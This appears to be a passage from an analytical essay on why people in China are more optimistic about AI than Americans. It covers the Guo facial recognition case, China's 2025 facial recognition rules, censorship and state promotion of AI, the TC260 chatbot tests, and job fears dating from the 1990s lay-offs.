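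China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021) explains the two rulings. In November 2020 a district court held that businesses may collect personal information if doing so is lawful, justified and necessary and the customer consents. Guo had agreed to fingerprints when he bought the pass, but never to facial recognition, so the park had to delete his photograph. In April 2021 a higher court in Hangzhou upheld the ruling and ordered the park to delete his fingerprints too, since it no longer had a use for them. The judges stressed that leaked biometric data such as faces and fingerprints could lead to discrimination or endanger people and property.

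Guo received 1,038 yuan ($158) in compensation, according to China Daily's *Court upholds ruling in facial recognition case* (2021). His victory was narrower than the publicity suggested. State media announced that people could now "bravely say no to facial recognition", but Shen (2021) points out in *China's first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling* that the higher court did not examine whether the park could keep turning away customers who said no. The district court had also rejected Guo's request to declare the park's notices invalid.

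Guo, who researches law and the digital economy, had brought the case partly to start a public discussion, and the case attracted national attention. He also submitted proposals for stricter limits on facial recognition while legislators were drafting China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021.

### What the rules of 2025 require

The internet regulator published draft rules specifically for facial recognition in August 2023. The final version took effect on 1 June 2025, with some changes intended to avoid excessive restrictions on the technology, according to Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, impose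 these main duties on organisations that process face data:

- They need a specific purpose and sufficient necessity, and must choose the method that affects people's rights least.
- They must explain the purpose, the method and how long they will keep the data. Where they rely on consent, people must give it separately and voluntarily and be able to withdraw it easily. For children under 14, a parent or guardian must consent.
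- They may not make facial recognition the only way to verify identity if another method can achieve the same purpose, and must offer a convenient alternative to anyone who refuses.
- They must keep face data inside the recognition device and not send it over the internet, unless the person separately consents or the law provides otherwise.
- They must assess the effects on privacy beforehand, and report to the authorities once they store the faces of 100,000 people.

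Under these rules, the wildlife park would have had to offer Guo another way in, since fingerprints had already worked. The rules also ban facial recognition equipment in hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms and toilets. The authorities have begun to enforce such limits. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) reports that a district office of the regulator in Chongqing penalised a company for collecting face data illegally.

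The state keeps much more freedom. Organisations may install facial recognition in public spaces only where it is necessary for public security, which is the reason the police would give for using it. Other national rules on identity checks take precedence over the right to an alternative, so the regulator can require parks to offer one at the gate while another authority requires a face scan for a SIM card. The measures also encourage companies to verify people through national identity databases, so that they store fewer faces themselves. This may well reduce leaks, but it makes the state more central to identity checks. The police ministry helped write the rules and also helps enforce them. The measures do not apply to research or the training of algorithms, though China's general privacy law still covers personal data.

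### Limits on the police in Europe and America

Western legislators have paid more attention to government use of the technology. In 2019 California banned facial recognition in police body cameras for three years. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 and banned its use by all city departments, including the police, and by private businesses such as hotels and restaurants.

The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent attack and locating suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Both bans have applied since February 2025. Police may still use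 facial recognition on recorded footage under other conditions. Campaigners consider even limited police use dangerous. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025) argues that the technology adds little security and undermines fundamental rights.

The Western public is less opposed to facial recognition than these laws and campaigns might suggest. Kostka and colleagues cite an American survey in which 56 per cent trusted the police to use it responsibly, 36 per cent trusted companies and 18 per cent trusted advertisers. In a British survey, 49 per cent supported police use with appropriate safeguards, while 77 per cent were uncomfortable with commercial use. By September 2025 Americans had become more comfortable with the technology, though many still doubted that their data were secure, according to Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition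 Tech* (2025). Distrust of companies is therefore common in both China and the West. The laws differ more than the opinions do, because Portland and the EU restrict the police directly, while the Chinese rules mostly restrict other users.

### Did worry about data replace worry about control?

This history might help explain why extinction has a smaller place in Chinese debate. People whose facial data is on sale for half a yuan have an urgent problem with AI, and may have little attention left for the possibility that machines will escape human control. The students at Tsinghua and Peking University who ranked surveillance first among the risks of AI seem to fit this explanation.

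But a ranking cannot show that one worry has displaced another, because some worry always ranks first. Displacement means that people would worry more about loss of control if they worried less about their data. Researchers could test this by showing news about leaked facial data to a random half of a Chinese sample and neutral news to the other half, then asking everyone about loss of control. If the claim is right, those who read about leaks should be less concerned about loss of control. Researchers could also follow the same people for several years to see whether victims of a data leak become less worried about loss of control than similar people whose data was not leaked.

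No one appears to have published such a test with Chinese respondents. The closest evidence is from the United States and Britain. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) examined the opposite fear, that talk of extinction makes people forget present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024, each participant saw either five headlines about existential risks, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none.

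The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, participants rated the impact of present harms slightly lower after reading them, but this result was statistically borderline and did not recur in the next experiment. In another, the headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing present harms. Concern about one AI risk can apparently increase concern about another, so a person alarmed by stolen face data might become more receptive to warnings about loss of control.

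Headlines about leaked faces could still affect readers differently from headlines about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's study can be used to check this, since one group read only about present harms. Their article charts that group's ratings of existential risk beside the control group's, but the text gives no estimate of the difference. Their data are public, so other researchers could calculate it.

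Facial recognition may also not be needed to explain the Chinese pattern. Hoes and Gilardi's participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, and in the 2026 Quinnipiac University poll more Americans worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Putting present misuse first is evidently common in countries with a different history of face scans. American cities were also arguing about facial recognition in 2019 and 2020, yet extinction still became a major subject in the United States in 2023. In China, losing control of strong AI was the most common worry in Zeng and Sun's survey, which began in May 2021, the month after the final ruling in Guo's case.

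Attention to face data could still draw institutions away from loss of control over AI, even if it does not make individuals worry less about it, because regulators have limited staff and newspapers have limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction about Hoes and Gilardi's results, which leave open how narratives about AI affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To show this effect in China, researchers would have to find that work on face data took money, staff or coverage that would otherwise have gone to loss of control.

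Facial recognition did at least give people in China a practical way to complain about AI. Guo could name a defendant, show a court the text message he had received and ask for a particular photograph to be deleted. Someone who fears that a future AI will escape human control has no comparable case to bring. Newspapers could also poll their readers about facial recognition in shops and housing estates. Government-owned media covered the lawsuit, which the BBC took as a sign that the Party was willing to let the public debate private use of the technology.

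## State promotion, censorship and confidence in regulation

Government-owned media let people argue about face scans at a wildlife park, but the government has much more at stake in AI as a whole. It could improve people's opinion of AI by promoting it, by suppressing criticism, or by reassuring people that it will keep dangerous products off the market. Reassurance can work even on people who know the dangers, as long as they trust the authorities to deal with them.

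### Targets, slogans and "social consensus"

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published the AI Plus plan on 26 August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, with measures ranging from crop breeding to care for the elderly. The plan aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Star describes these as targets for AI to penetrate Chinese society, which overstates their scope. The plan's examples of smart devices include cars, phones and wearables with AI built in, so someone could count towards the target by replacing a broken phone, without having any opinion of AI.

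The plan ends by ordering stronger "propaganda and guidance" to build "a broad and cohesive social consensus". (The Chinese word for propaganda, *xuanchuan*, also covers ordinary publicity.) The government evidently doubts that this consensus exists yet, since an official explanation of the plan in Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025) lists divergent views on the role of AI among the obstacles.

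In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, to "prioritize practical application" at a study session on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). He also spoke of AI's risks and asked for new laws and systems to monitor them, according to Xinhua's longer report, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which CSET translated.

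The emphasis on applications may affect the debate on extinction more than praise of AI does. IT之家's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026) cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who describes China as "AI-pilled, but not AGI-pilled", meaning it takes AI very seriously without making AGI its central goal. The AI Plus plan has no target for AGI. People who hear about AI mainly as a tool for farms and hospitals have little occasion to ask whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

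The plan came too late to explain the polls, since 78 per cent of Chinese respondents already saw more benefits than drawbacks in 2022. But the government was already promoting AI in 2017, when it announced that China should become a world leader in the field by 2030. Researchers have studied how the Chinese media covered AI in those years.

### Chinese and Western news about AI

*Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2020) examined 140,000 articles about AI from 2015 to 2018. (Jing Zeng, the lead researcher, is not the Yi Zeng who ran the surveys on strong AI.) It compared People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's main newspaper, with WeChat, where the researchers expected to find challenges to the official view. But coverage on both was strongly positive, dwelt on AI's economic potential and contained little critical debate.

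This could mean that official promotion had persuaded people, but Zeng and colleagues also found that companies and government bodies dominated the discussion on WeChat, so much of the similarity may come from who publishes there. Such a sample would probably also miss articles that censors had already deleted.

*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* compared newspapers in four countries using content analysis and topic modelling, in which software sorts articles by the words that tend to occur together. British and American newspapers had more dystopian accounts of generative AI, while Chinese and Indian ones had more utopian accounts, about technological leadership, economic growth and social progress. The Western papers' dystopian accounts were mainly about lost jobs and misinformation, so the contrast is not evidence that they wrote more about extinction.

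The contrast is also one of degree. In *AI anxiety?*, Wang, Downey and Yang applied topic modelling to coverage from 2011 to 2022 in nine newspapers in Britain, China and India. They found both hopeful and fearful accounts of AI, and concluded that each country's debate tended to reflect its priorities and worries.

A broader review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), overstates the case when it reports that risk is almost entirely absent from Chinese state-aligned media. The review relies on Carolijn van Noort's study of CGTN, the state's broadcaster for foreign audiences, and that study's title names fear as well as pride and hope. CGTN's output is also weak evidence of what people in China read.

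Extinction is a minor subject in most of the world's English-language news as well. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used the AI model GPT-4o to summarise every negative effect the articles mentioned, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Of six kinds of risk, societal risks were the most common. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones, although the period included the pause letter and the 2023 extinction statement.

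Allaham and colleagues searched only for articles in English, so they could not measure what Chinese readers see. No published study appears to have counted mentions of extinction in Chinese-language and Western news with the same method. Until one does, the claim that Chinese media neglect the subject depends on the impressions of people who read both.

Favourable coverage would also have to change minds. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that news can do this, but five headlines had only a modest effect. Years of one-sided coverage might have a much larger effect, or people might get used to it and stop noticing.

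### Deleted posts and "Luddite" taxi drivers

The clearest reported case of suppression is the removal of posts about self-driving crashes. The Star suggests that officials are promoting AI as an economic engine and may be silencing pessimists for that reason. It also mentions that state media have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. This ridicules the drivers' fears but, unlike censorship, still tells readers that the drivers are worried.

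The deletion of crash posts fits broader research on Chinese censorship. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors tolerated much criticism of officials but removed posts that could spur collective action. A crash has victims, angry relatives and a company to blame, so a popular post about one could lead to a protest.

A lot of criticism of AI gets past Chinese censors. According to Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*, Chinese outlets have published dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found a wide range of concerns in discussions of AI ethics on both WeChat and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Farquharson (2026), in *China’s AI Jobs Problem*, contrasts the "striking confidence" of state media commentary with Chinese economists' openly stated fears that AI will push down employment and demand.

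Ordinary users often express concern about AI indirectly. In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang (2025) analysed 20,037 posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025 on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Institutions mostly posted about complying with the rules, while ordinary users expressed emotions, particularly through satire. Satire is harder than direct complaint for censors to classify and for researchers to count as concern.

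Online discussion may become easier to control as AI improves. The State Council's plan calls for AI that can identify information online precisely and deal with risks in real time. Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) describes a Politburo session on governing the internet, held in November 2025. CSET, which translated the report, concluded that the Party still worries about its hold on online discussion but that Xi sees AI as more of a help than a threat to that hold.

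### Is talk of extinction forbidden?

None of the known cases of censorship involves posts about human extinction. The Star's example is about car crashes, and the internet regulator's campaign of autumn 2025 targeted pessimism in general. There is also a good deal of evidence that people in China are allowed to raise the subject. Yi Zeng and Kang Sun surveyed more than a thousand people on whether strong AI threatened human existence, distributing the questionnaire on WeChat. Global Times reported the warning by Anthropic's researchers. Xi has told Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control".

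The regulator's content standard for chatbots lists 31 risks, none of which is about predictions of what AI will do. The list begins with threats to the political system and national unity, and continues with discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. One item covers "false and harmful information", which an official could stretch to include a frightening forecast about AI, but no such case is known.

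Talk of existential risk therefore seems to be rare in China rather than banned. This conclusion could be wrong, because deleted posts leave few traces and stories that editors drop as a precaution leave none. Researchers could test it by collecting new posts about AI every few minutes and checking later which ones had disappeared. If posts about extinction vanished no more often than equally popular posts about another AI topic, such as translation software, censorship of the topic itself would be unlikely to explain why it is rare.

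Censorship could also reduce coverage of extinction risk indirectly, by discouraging the criticism of government that helps make warnings newsworthy. Western newspaper readers often encounter the idea of human extinction from AI in disputes over whether governments or companies are acting recklessly. A Chinese scientist can warn that AI might threaten humanity, but it would be much riskier to add that the Party's own AI plan makes this more likely.

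### Unions and campaign groups

Western critics of AI usually have the backing of an organisation, but few such organisations can exist in China. For *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2025) interviewed 40 experts about their visions of AI, 18 in the United States, 12 in Germany and 10 in China. They spoke to four people from non-governmental organisations in each of the two Western countries but to none in China, where they found few civil society groups that deal with AI. Chinese journalists gave them advice but declined to be interviewed. All ten Chinese interviewees worked in companies or universities, so the study also illustrates which Chinese opinions outsiders get to hear.

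In June 2026, the newspaper of China's official union federation published an editorial calling for a "dam" to protect workers' rights as AI spreads (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*). The editorial asked for stronger oversight of algorithms and argued that the market alone should not decide on automation whose only purpose is to cut jobs. However, the federation answers to the Party, and the editorial was an appeal to government agencies. An independent American union might have made the same demands, but it could also have called a strike, as Hollywood's writers did in 2023, partly over AI.

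Independent unions would not necessarily make people hostile to AI. In Germany, Richter and colleagues found that unions and industry both promoted cooperation on AI innovation. Union members may even worry less if they expect to have a say in how their employer uses AI.

Campaign groups matter more than unions in the debate about extinction risk. Small non-profit organisations published the pause letter and the 2023 extinction statement, which turned the private worries of individual scientists into news. China has few independent organisations that could draft a statement, collect signatures and call reporters on behalf of scientists with the same worries. This helps to explain why extinction is less prominent in Chinese public debate. It does much less to explain why so many people in China tell pollsters that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, because most people everywhere form a view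 on that question without ever hearing from a campaign group.

### Strict rules as reassurance

Chinese parents told The New York Times that they were comfortable letting their children use AI toys and educational tools because they believed the government would not permit the models to produce anything harmful. These parents know that a chatbot can say terrible things to a child, but they are optimistic because they think the government checks the models.

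A checking system does exist. The requirements that the standards committee TC260 issued in 2024 explain how a company should test its chatbot:

- The company's staff put at least 1,000 questions from a test bank to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in a sample that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions in another sample that it ought to answer, including questions about China's political system and history. A chatbot therefore can't pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.

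Such tests should catch a toy that swears or gives instructions for making weapons, so parents can reasonably take some comfort from them. But the tests cover what a model tells its users, which is poor evidence of whether a much more capable system would resist being switched off. Strict regulation of chatbots is therefore not a good reason to feel safe from loss of control over AI.

One of Richter and colleagues' Chinese interviewees similarly argued that people trust nobody will misuse their data because China has strong laws and cracks down on internet crime. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 survey in which 80 per cent of respondents were concerned about lax security for facial data. Some other interviewees called efforts to regulate AI and add ethics largely cosmetic, and said that companies often treat their ethics teams as obstacles.

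Chinese consumers have not always trusted regulators. In 2008 baby milk contaminated with melamine killed six infants and made about 300,000 ill, and for years afterwards many parents bought foreign brands. Public confidence can apparently collapse after one well-publicised failure. Censoring news of such failures may therefore help to preserve it, because people who never hear about a self-driving crash will overestimate how well the authorities keep dangerous cars off the road.

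### Trust in government as a regulator

According to AI Index figures reported by IT之家, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 81 per cent of people in Singapore, 76 per cent in Indonesia and 73 per cent in Malaysia. In those three Asian countries, more people were excited about AI products than nervous about them. This pattern fits the idea that trust in regulators makes people optimistic about AI.

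The published results for this question have no Chinese figure, so the evidence for China has to come from other sources. In the KPMG study, confidence in institutions and safeguards predicted trust in AI much better than expected benefits did, across all 47 countries. Edelman's polls find very high trust in government and other institutions in China, though some respondents may be giving the safe answer. According to a Bloomberg analysis summarised by IT之家, the two publics differ mainly in whether they expect to share in the benefits and whether they think technology companies obey the government.

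In the Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans’ Skepticism of AI* (2026), Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, describes Americans who feel that AI is "forced upon them" or that they must accept it to keep their jobs. Chinese employees may have no more control than American ones. If they are less resentful, it may be because they expect the state to step in when companies go too far, but nobody has shown this.

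An experiment could test whether government approval makes Chinese parents more willing to buy AI toys. Researchers would describe the same toy to two random groups of parents, tell only one group that it had passed the government's tests, and ask both whether they would buy it. If reassurance works as the parents in the interviews suggest, the group told about the tests should be clearly more willing. Repeating the experiment in the United States would show whether government approval has less effect on American parents.

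### Why optimists want regulation

Among students at Tsinghua and Peking University, 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm and 85.3 per cent wanted the state to regulate it, so at least 65 per cent must have held both views. The two views are compatible unless regulation is a way of stopping AI. People who like flying also want aircraft inspected, and the inspections make them more willing to fly.

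Americans also support regulation, but for a different reason. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 70 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI, but in the Index's later figures only 31 per cent trusted it to do so. Many Americans apparently want rules because they are alarmed, but doubt that they will get good ones. Support for regulation is therefore a poor measure of how worried people are, since both confident and frightened people can favour it.

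It is also politically easier for Chinese optimists to support regulation because the government both regulates and promotes AI. Asking for more state control does not mean siding with AI's opponents. Some respondents may simply have been agreeing with official policy. But Chinese writers disagree about who should be in charge. In the discussions Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied, the cultural elite on WeChat put more emphasis on government, while the general public on Zhihu emphasised people's own responsibility and were less willing to let companies regulate themselves.

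### Similar optimism in countries with freer media

Indians and Indonesians are nearly as optimistic about AI as people in China, which is odd if state messaging caused the optimism in China, because they can read much more criticism of their governments. A defender of the explanation could reply that a government can promote AI without censoring the press. Indian newspapers were also among the more utopian in the four-country comparison. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covered six countries but not China, found that Indian and Israeli outlets gave much less coverage to socioeconomic and environmental risks than American and British ones. Indian editors may print good news about AI because readers want it, advertisers pay for it or their government promotes it too.

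This reply preserves the idea that coverage affects public opinion. But if Indian newspapers are optimistic about AI without a propaganda department, Chinese newspapers might be optimistic without one too, and Party propaganda would then explain less of their optimism. Newspapers may also be following their readers' optimism instead of causing it.

Japan is hard to reconcile with the idea that state promotion alone makes the public optimistic about AI. The experts cited by the Maxwell School say that Japan, China and India, unlike the United States, tie AI to solving national problems. Yet in the 2022 Ipsos poll only 42 per cent of Japanese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States and 78 per cent in China.

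The Party's messaging could still add to an optimism that people would have anyway, and the Ipsos figures allow a rough estimate of how much. In 2022 China was 43 points more favourable than the United States, but only 16 points more than South Korea and 7 more than India. If Chinese opinion would match South Korean opinion without the Party's control of the media, that control accounts for 16 of the 43 points, or a little over a third. With India as the comparison, it accounts for about a sixth. Neither country closely matches what China would be with a free press, and some of China's extra points could come from respondents' fear of giving the wrong answer.

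## Growth, lay-offs and the fear of falling behind

State messaging probably explains only part of Chinese optimism about AI, and many writers look to recent Chinese history to explain the rest. They disagree about what people learned from it. Some say that decades of growth led people to expect good things from technology. Zilan Qian argued in Asterisk in May 2026 that people also learned from mass lay-offs to fear being left behind by technology. Someone who learned either lesson could tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

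### Rising living standards and national pride

The technology writer Afra Wang illustrates the hopeful reading with her grandmother, who once had to walk five hours to buy a clock so that she could send her children to school on time. Today her grandmother is addicted to online shopping on her phone, and delivery drones fly above her flat. In a newsletter quoted in The Star, Wang writes that AI looks like "the next turn of a wheel that has only ever spun forward".

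China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres by 2025, about six times as much as the European Union had in 2023. Many Chinese people went from cash to paying by phone without ever holding a bank card. In The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026), Cao Xuenan, who studies the social effects of new technology, says that Chinese workers have lived with rapid economic change for about 30 years. AI therefore upsets their expectations less than those of professionals in Europe and the United States.

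Schools teach a national version of the same lesson. Every pupil learns about what the Chinese call the "century of humiliation", from the start of the first Opium War in 1839 to the Communist victory in 1949, when foreign powers repeatedly defeated China. Pupils learn that the Qing dynasty closed the country off, missed the industrial revolution and lost to the Europeans and Japanese. They also learn the saying 落后就要挨打 (*luohou jiu yao aida*), "those who fall behind get beaten", which comes from a 1931 remark by Stalin that Mao adapted in 1956. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* connects this history with the pride that people in China take in Huawei and DeepSeek, whose founders they see as defenders of the nation.

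A 2024 national survey found this pride to be widespread. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Citizens' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, report that 83.2 per cent of respondents had confidence in China's development of AI. Rural residents knew less about AI than city-dwellers and used it less, yet a larger share of them were "very confident" (50.8 per cent, compared with 44 per cent). National pride might explain this difference, since personal convenience can hardly do so.

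The idea that growth has made Chinese people optimistic about technology fits the young less well. Youth unemployment is close to 17 per cent, growth has slowed, and ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes young people who doubt that they will live better than their parents. If the idea is right, this generation should eventually be less optimistic about technology.

### The lay-offs of the 1990s and the "last bus"

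Qian looks at the people who lost out during the same decades. In 1997 the government decided to keep strategic state enterprises and let the others restructure, merge or collapse. By the end of 1999 more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs, many of them in the industrial north-east. In Tiexi, a factory district of the city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were out of work by the late 1990s. They lost more than their wages, because the *danwei*, or work unit, had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare.

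The government set up centres that offered laid-off workers allowances and retraining, but the money was often too little or never arrived. One local official embezzled the subsidies of 556 workers. Meanwhile the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold in ten years. Some people got rich while others were ruined, and many concluded that those who failed had not tried hard enough. Officials described the restructuring as inevitable.

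The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality. People see each new trend as a bus to prosperity and fear it will be the last, so they rush to board whether or not they like where it is going. According to Qian, English was one such trend around 2000, and programming was another in the late 2010s. Someone might call English "beneficial" because everybody believes the future belongs to English speakers, but hardly ever use it.

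Qian sees the same rush in AI. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies' offices so that engineers could install OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's own device. The government had repeatedly warned that OpenClaw posed security risks, which suggests to Qian that fear was driving people to adopt it faster than officials wanted. Selena Guo of the advisory firm China Policy told ChinaTalk about a similar fear, that an employer will hire somebody else who knows how to use OpenClaw.

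These examples show that many people were eager, but not why. About one in 5,600 of the population paid for courses, and the queues included pensioners, who had no job to lose. Pensioners may still have feared exclusion, since anyone who cannot pay by phone in China already struggles in many shops. Or they may have been curious.

The interviews in The Star are better evidence of motive. Reporters from The Straits Times spoke to more than 30 workers and job seekers, mostly in large cities, and found little resistance to AI but much resignation. "I am worried, but worrying is useless," said Joshua Zhang, a software tester who regularly uses his company's AI models. Others were hopeful, including Candice Sun, who works in business development. She expected AI to create new jobs as well as destroy old ones and was fairly relaxed about it.

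### Where the 95 and 49 per cent come from

Qian also cites survey figures showing that 95 per cent of people in China are willing to accept AI, but 49 per cent believe that it will replace jobs. The origin of these figures is uncertain. The closest match is *AI in the Workplace* (2025), a report on 11,814 science and technology workers by Zhang Xiaomeng, a professor at the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business. In that survey, 95.82 per cent had at least tried AI tools. The report also cites a 2023 study by Peking University and the recruitment site Zhaopin, in which 48.7 per cent thought that AI could do their jobs.

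If Qian's figures come from there, they describe two different groups of workers, and the larger figure measures use, not acceptance. The KPMG study is another possible source, because it asked about both acceptance and job replacement. But Gillespie and colleagues put the share of people in China who accept or approve of AI at 92 per cent, not 95.

If the same people had given both answers, at least 44 per cent of them would have accepted AI while expecting it to replace jobs. If the figures come from two surveys, they cannot show how many people hold both views.

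An older survey supports Qian's point more firmly. In the 2018 poll by China Central Television and Tencent, 31.7 per cent said they already felt that AI threatened their livelihoods and 50.6 per cent expected to feel this later, according to TechNode (2018). Ninety per cent said they would study AI if they had the chance. If everyone answered both questions, then well before ChatGPT at least 72 per cent saw AI as a present or future threat to their livelihoods and wanted to study it.

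### Can polls tell hope from fear?

In the usual poll, anyone who agrees that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks counts as an optimist. That includes people who enjoy using the products and people who dislike them but think that China needs AI and that anyone who ignores it will be unemployed. Qian adds that people may approve of something for the country while expecting to suffer from it themselves, and quotes an economist who compared the 1998 reforms to major surgery that the patient could not have survived without.

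Qian is right about questions that offer only agreement or disagreement, but pollsters can ask better ones. Tang and colleagues asked how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life and let them answer that they felt hope and worry equally. They analysed 15,149 answers from people aged 18 to 69 in every mainland province, about a third of them from interviews at home, and weighted the results to match the population. Of the respondents, 48.4 per cent felt hope and worry equally and 31.6 per cent were mainly hopeful, so at most 20 per cent were mainly worried.

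The Pew Research Center asked Americans a nearly identical question in 2025. Ten per cent were more excited than concerned, and 50 per cent were more concerned than excited. The countries therefore do differ, but more in China's smaller share of pessimists than in its larger share of enthusiasts. The Chinese survey came from a state institute, so some respondents may have concealed their worries.

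People can feel both hope and worry without the worry causing their approval. If worry did cause approval, the two should tend to rise together. *Cognition and Empowerment* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) compared surveys of Chinese city-dwellers from 2019 (4,000 respondents) and 2023 (5,000).

| Agreement, out of 100 points | Aged 18 to 35, 2019 | Aged 18 to 35, 2023 | Over 35, 2019 | Over 35, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
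| "I am optimistic about AI" | 76.5 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 64.6 |
| "I worry about the harms of AI" | 36.1 | 48.5 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| "I am anxious that I cannot keep up with technology" | 42.2 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 54.7 |

In both age groups, anxiety about keeping up rose while optimism fell. This counts against the idea that fear of falling behind produces optimism. Qian could reply that the fear produces only a belief that AI is necessary, which polls on benefits and drawbacks record as optimism.

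More than 60 per cent of the 2023 respondents said they were actively learning about AI, as the "last bus" idea predicts. But young people and graduates were the most likely to be learning, while older and less educated people were more anxious about keeping up. Perhaps the most anxious people lack the time or schooling to act on their fear. Among technology workers, however, Zhang Xiaomeng found that older and better educated people both used AI more and worried more about losing their jobs to it.

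Comparing age groups is another way to examine the effect of the lay-offs. People who were 60 to 69 when Tang and colleagues surveyed them had been in their thirties and early forties in 1998. They were the age group most likely to expect AI to replace their job (56.5 per cent), and 34.2 per cent of them strongly agreed that AI is a good thing, compared with 19.9 per cent of people under 30. We would expect this combination of high fear and high approval in this generation if Qian's argument is right. However, rural people were also more likely to expect replacement (48.7 per cent) than urban people (38.1 per cent), although the lay-offs mainly hit urban state workers. Lower education among older and rural people may explain much of both results.

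### Job fears in 2025 and 2026

Chinese surveys on AI and jobs differ greatly in their respondents and in how they define worry. *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese* (Wei, 2026) cites one in which concern about displacement fell sharply in 2025. S&P Global (2026) found that young adults in India strongly agreed that AI will replace jobs, and found a milder fear of losing work to AI in China and South Korea.

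| Survey | Respondents in China | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 2024 | 15,149 adults | over 40% expect AI to replace their job or the one they want |
| Zhang Xiaomeng, 2025 | 11,814 science and technology workers | 86% worry about replacement |
| Tencent Research Institute, 2025 (cited by ChinaTalk) | over 3,000 internet users | nearly 80% worry that AI will devalue their skills |
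| Survey cited by Wei, 2025 | general survey | 39% concerned about displacement, down from 60.5% |

The Star reports that 86 per cent of these workers thought they might be unemployed within three years because of AI. In Zhang Xiaomeng's own, less alarming summary, 86 per cent were worried about being replaced, and 67.57 per cent expected to lose their jobs to AI within five years. That is still a remarkable share, but technology workers are not typical of the Chinese workforce.

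Today's AI mostly threatens desk jobs, so ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese workers have less to fear than Americans. It estimates that roughly 72 per cent of Chinese workers do physical work, against 47 per cent in the United States. This may well be right about the actual danger, but people see it differently. In the national survey, 47.7 per cent of farmers expected AI to replace their work, a larger share than in the population as a whole.

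These surveys suggest that many people in China see AI as a threat to jobs, so a lack of awareness is unlikely to explain Chinese optimism about it. More than 40 per cent of adults in the national survey expected AI to replace their job or the one they wanted, and Zhang Xiaomeng cites a finding that more than half of American adults worry about being replaced. If so many people in both countries see the threat, much of the contrast in general attitudes must come from something else, such as what people think they can do about it or whether they expect help.

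### Courts, ministries and the promise of protection

In the 1990s many laid-off workers learned that the state would not rescue them. The government now says that AI must not deprive people of their livelihoods. On 27 January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security announced that it would issue documents on AI's effect on employment, according to ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss*. A newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, had already discussed legislation on the subject. At the end of May it was still unclear when the ministry's guidance would be ready.

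Courts have moved faster. A company in Hangzhou told a 35-year-old project manager that AI could take over his role and that his monthly pay would fall from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan, then dismissed him when he refused. The court ruled the dismissal illegal and awarded him 260,000 yuan. A labour arbitration panel in Beijing had rejected a similar argument from an employer in December 2025. Companies may still automate, but under these decisions they cannot lawfully dismiss someone just because AI can do the job more cheaply.

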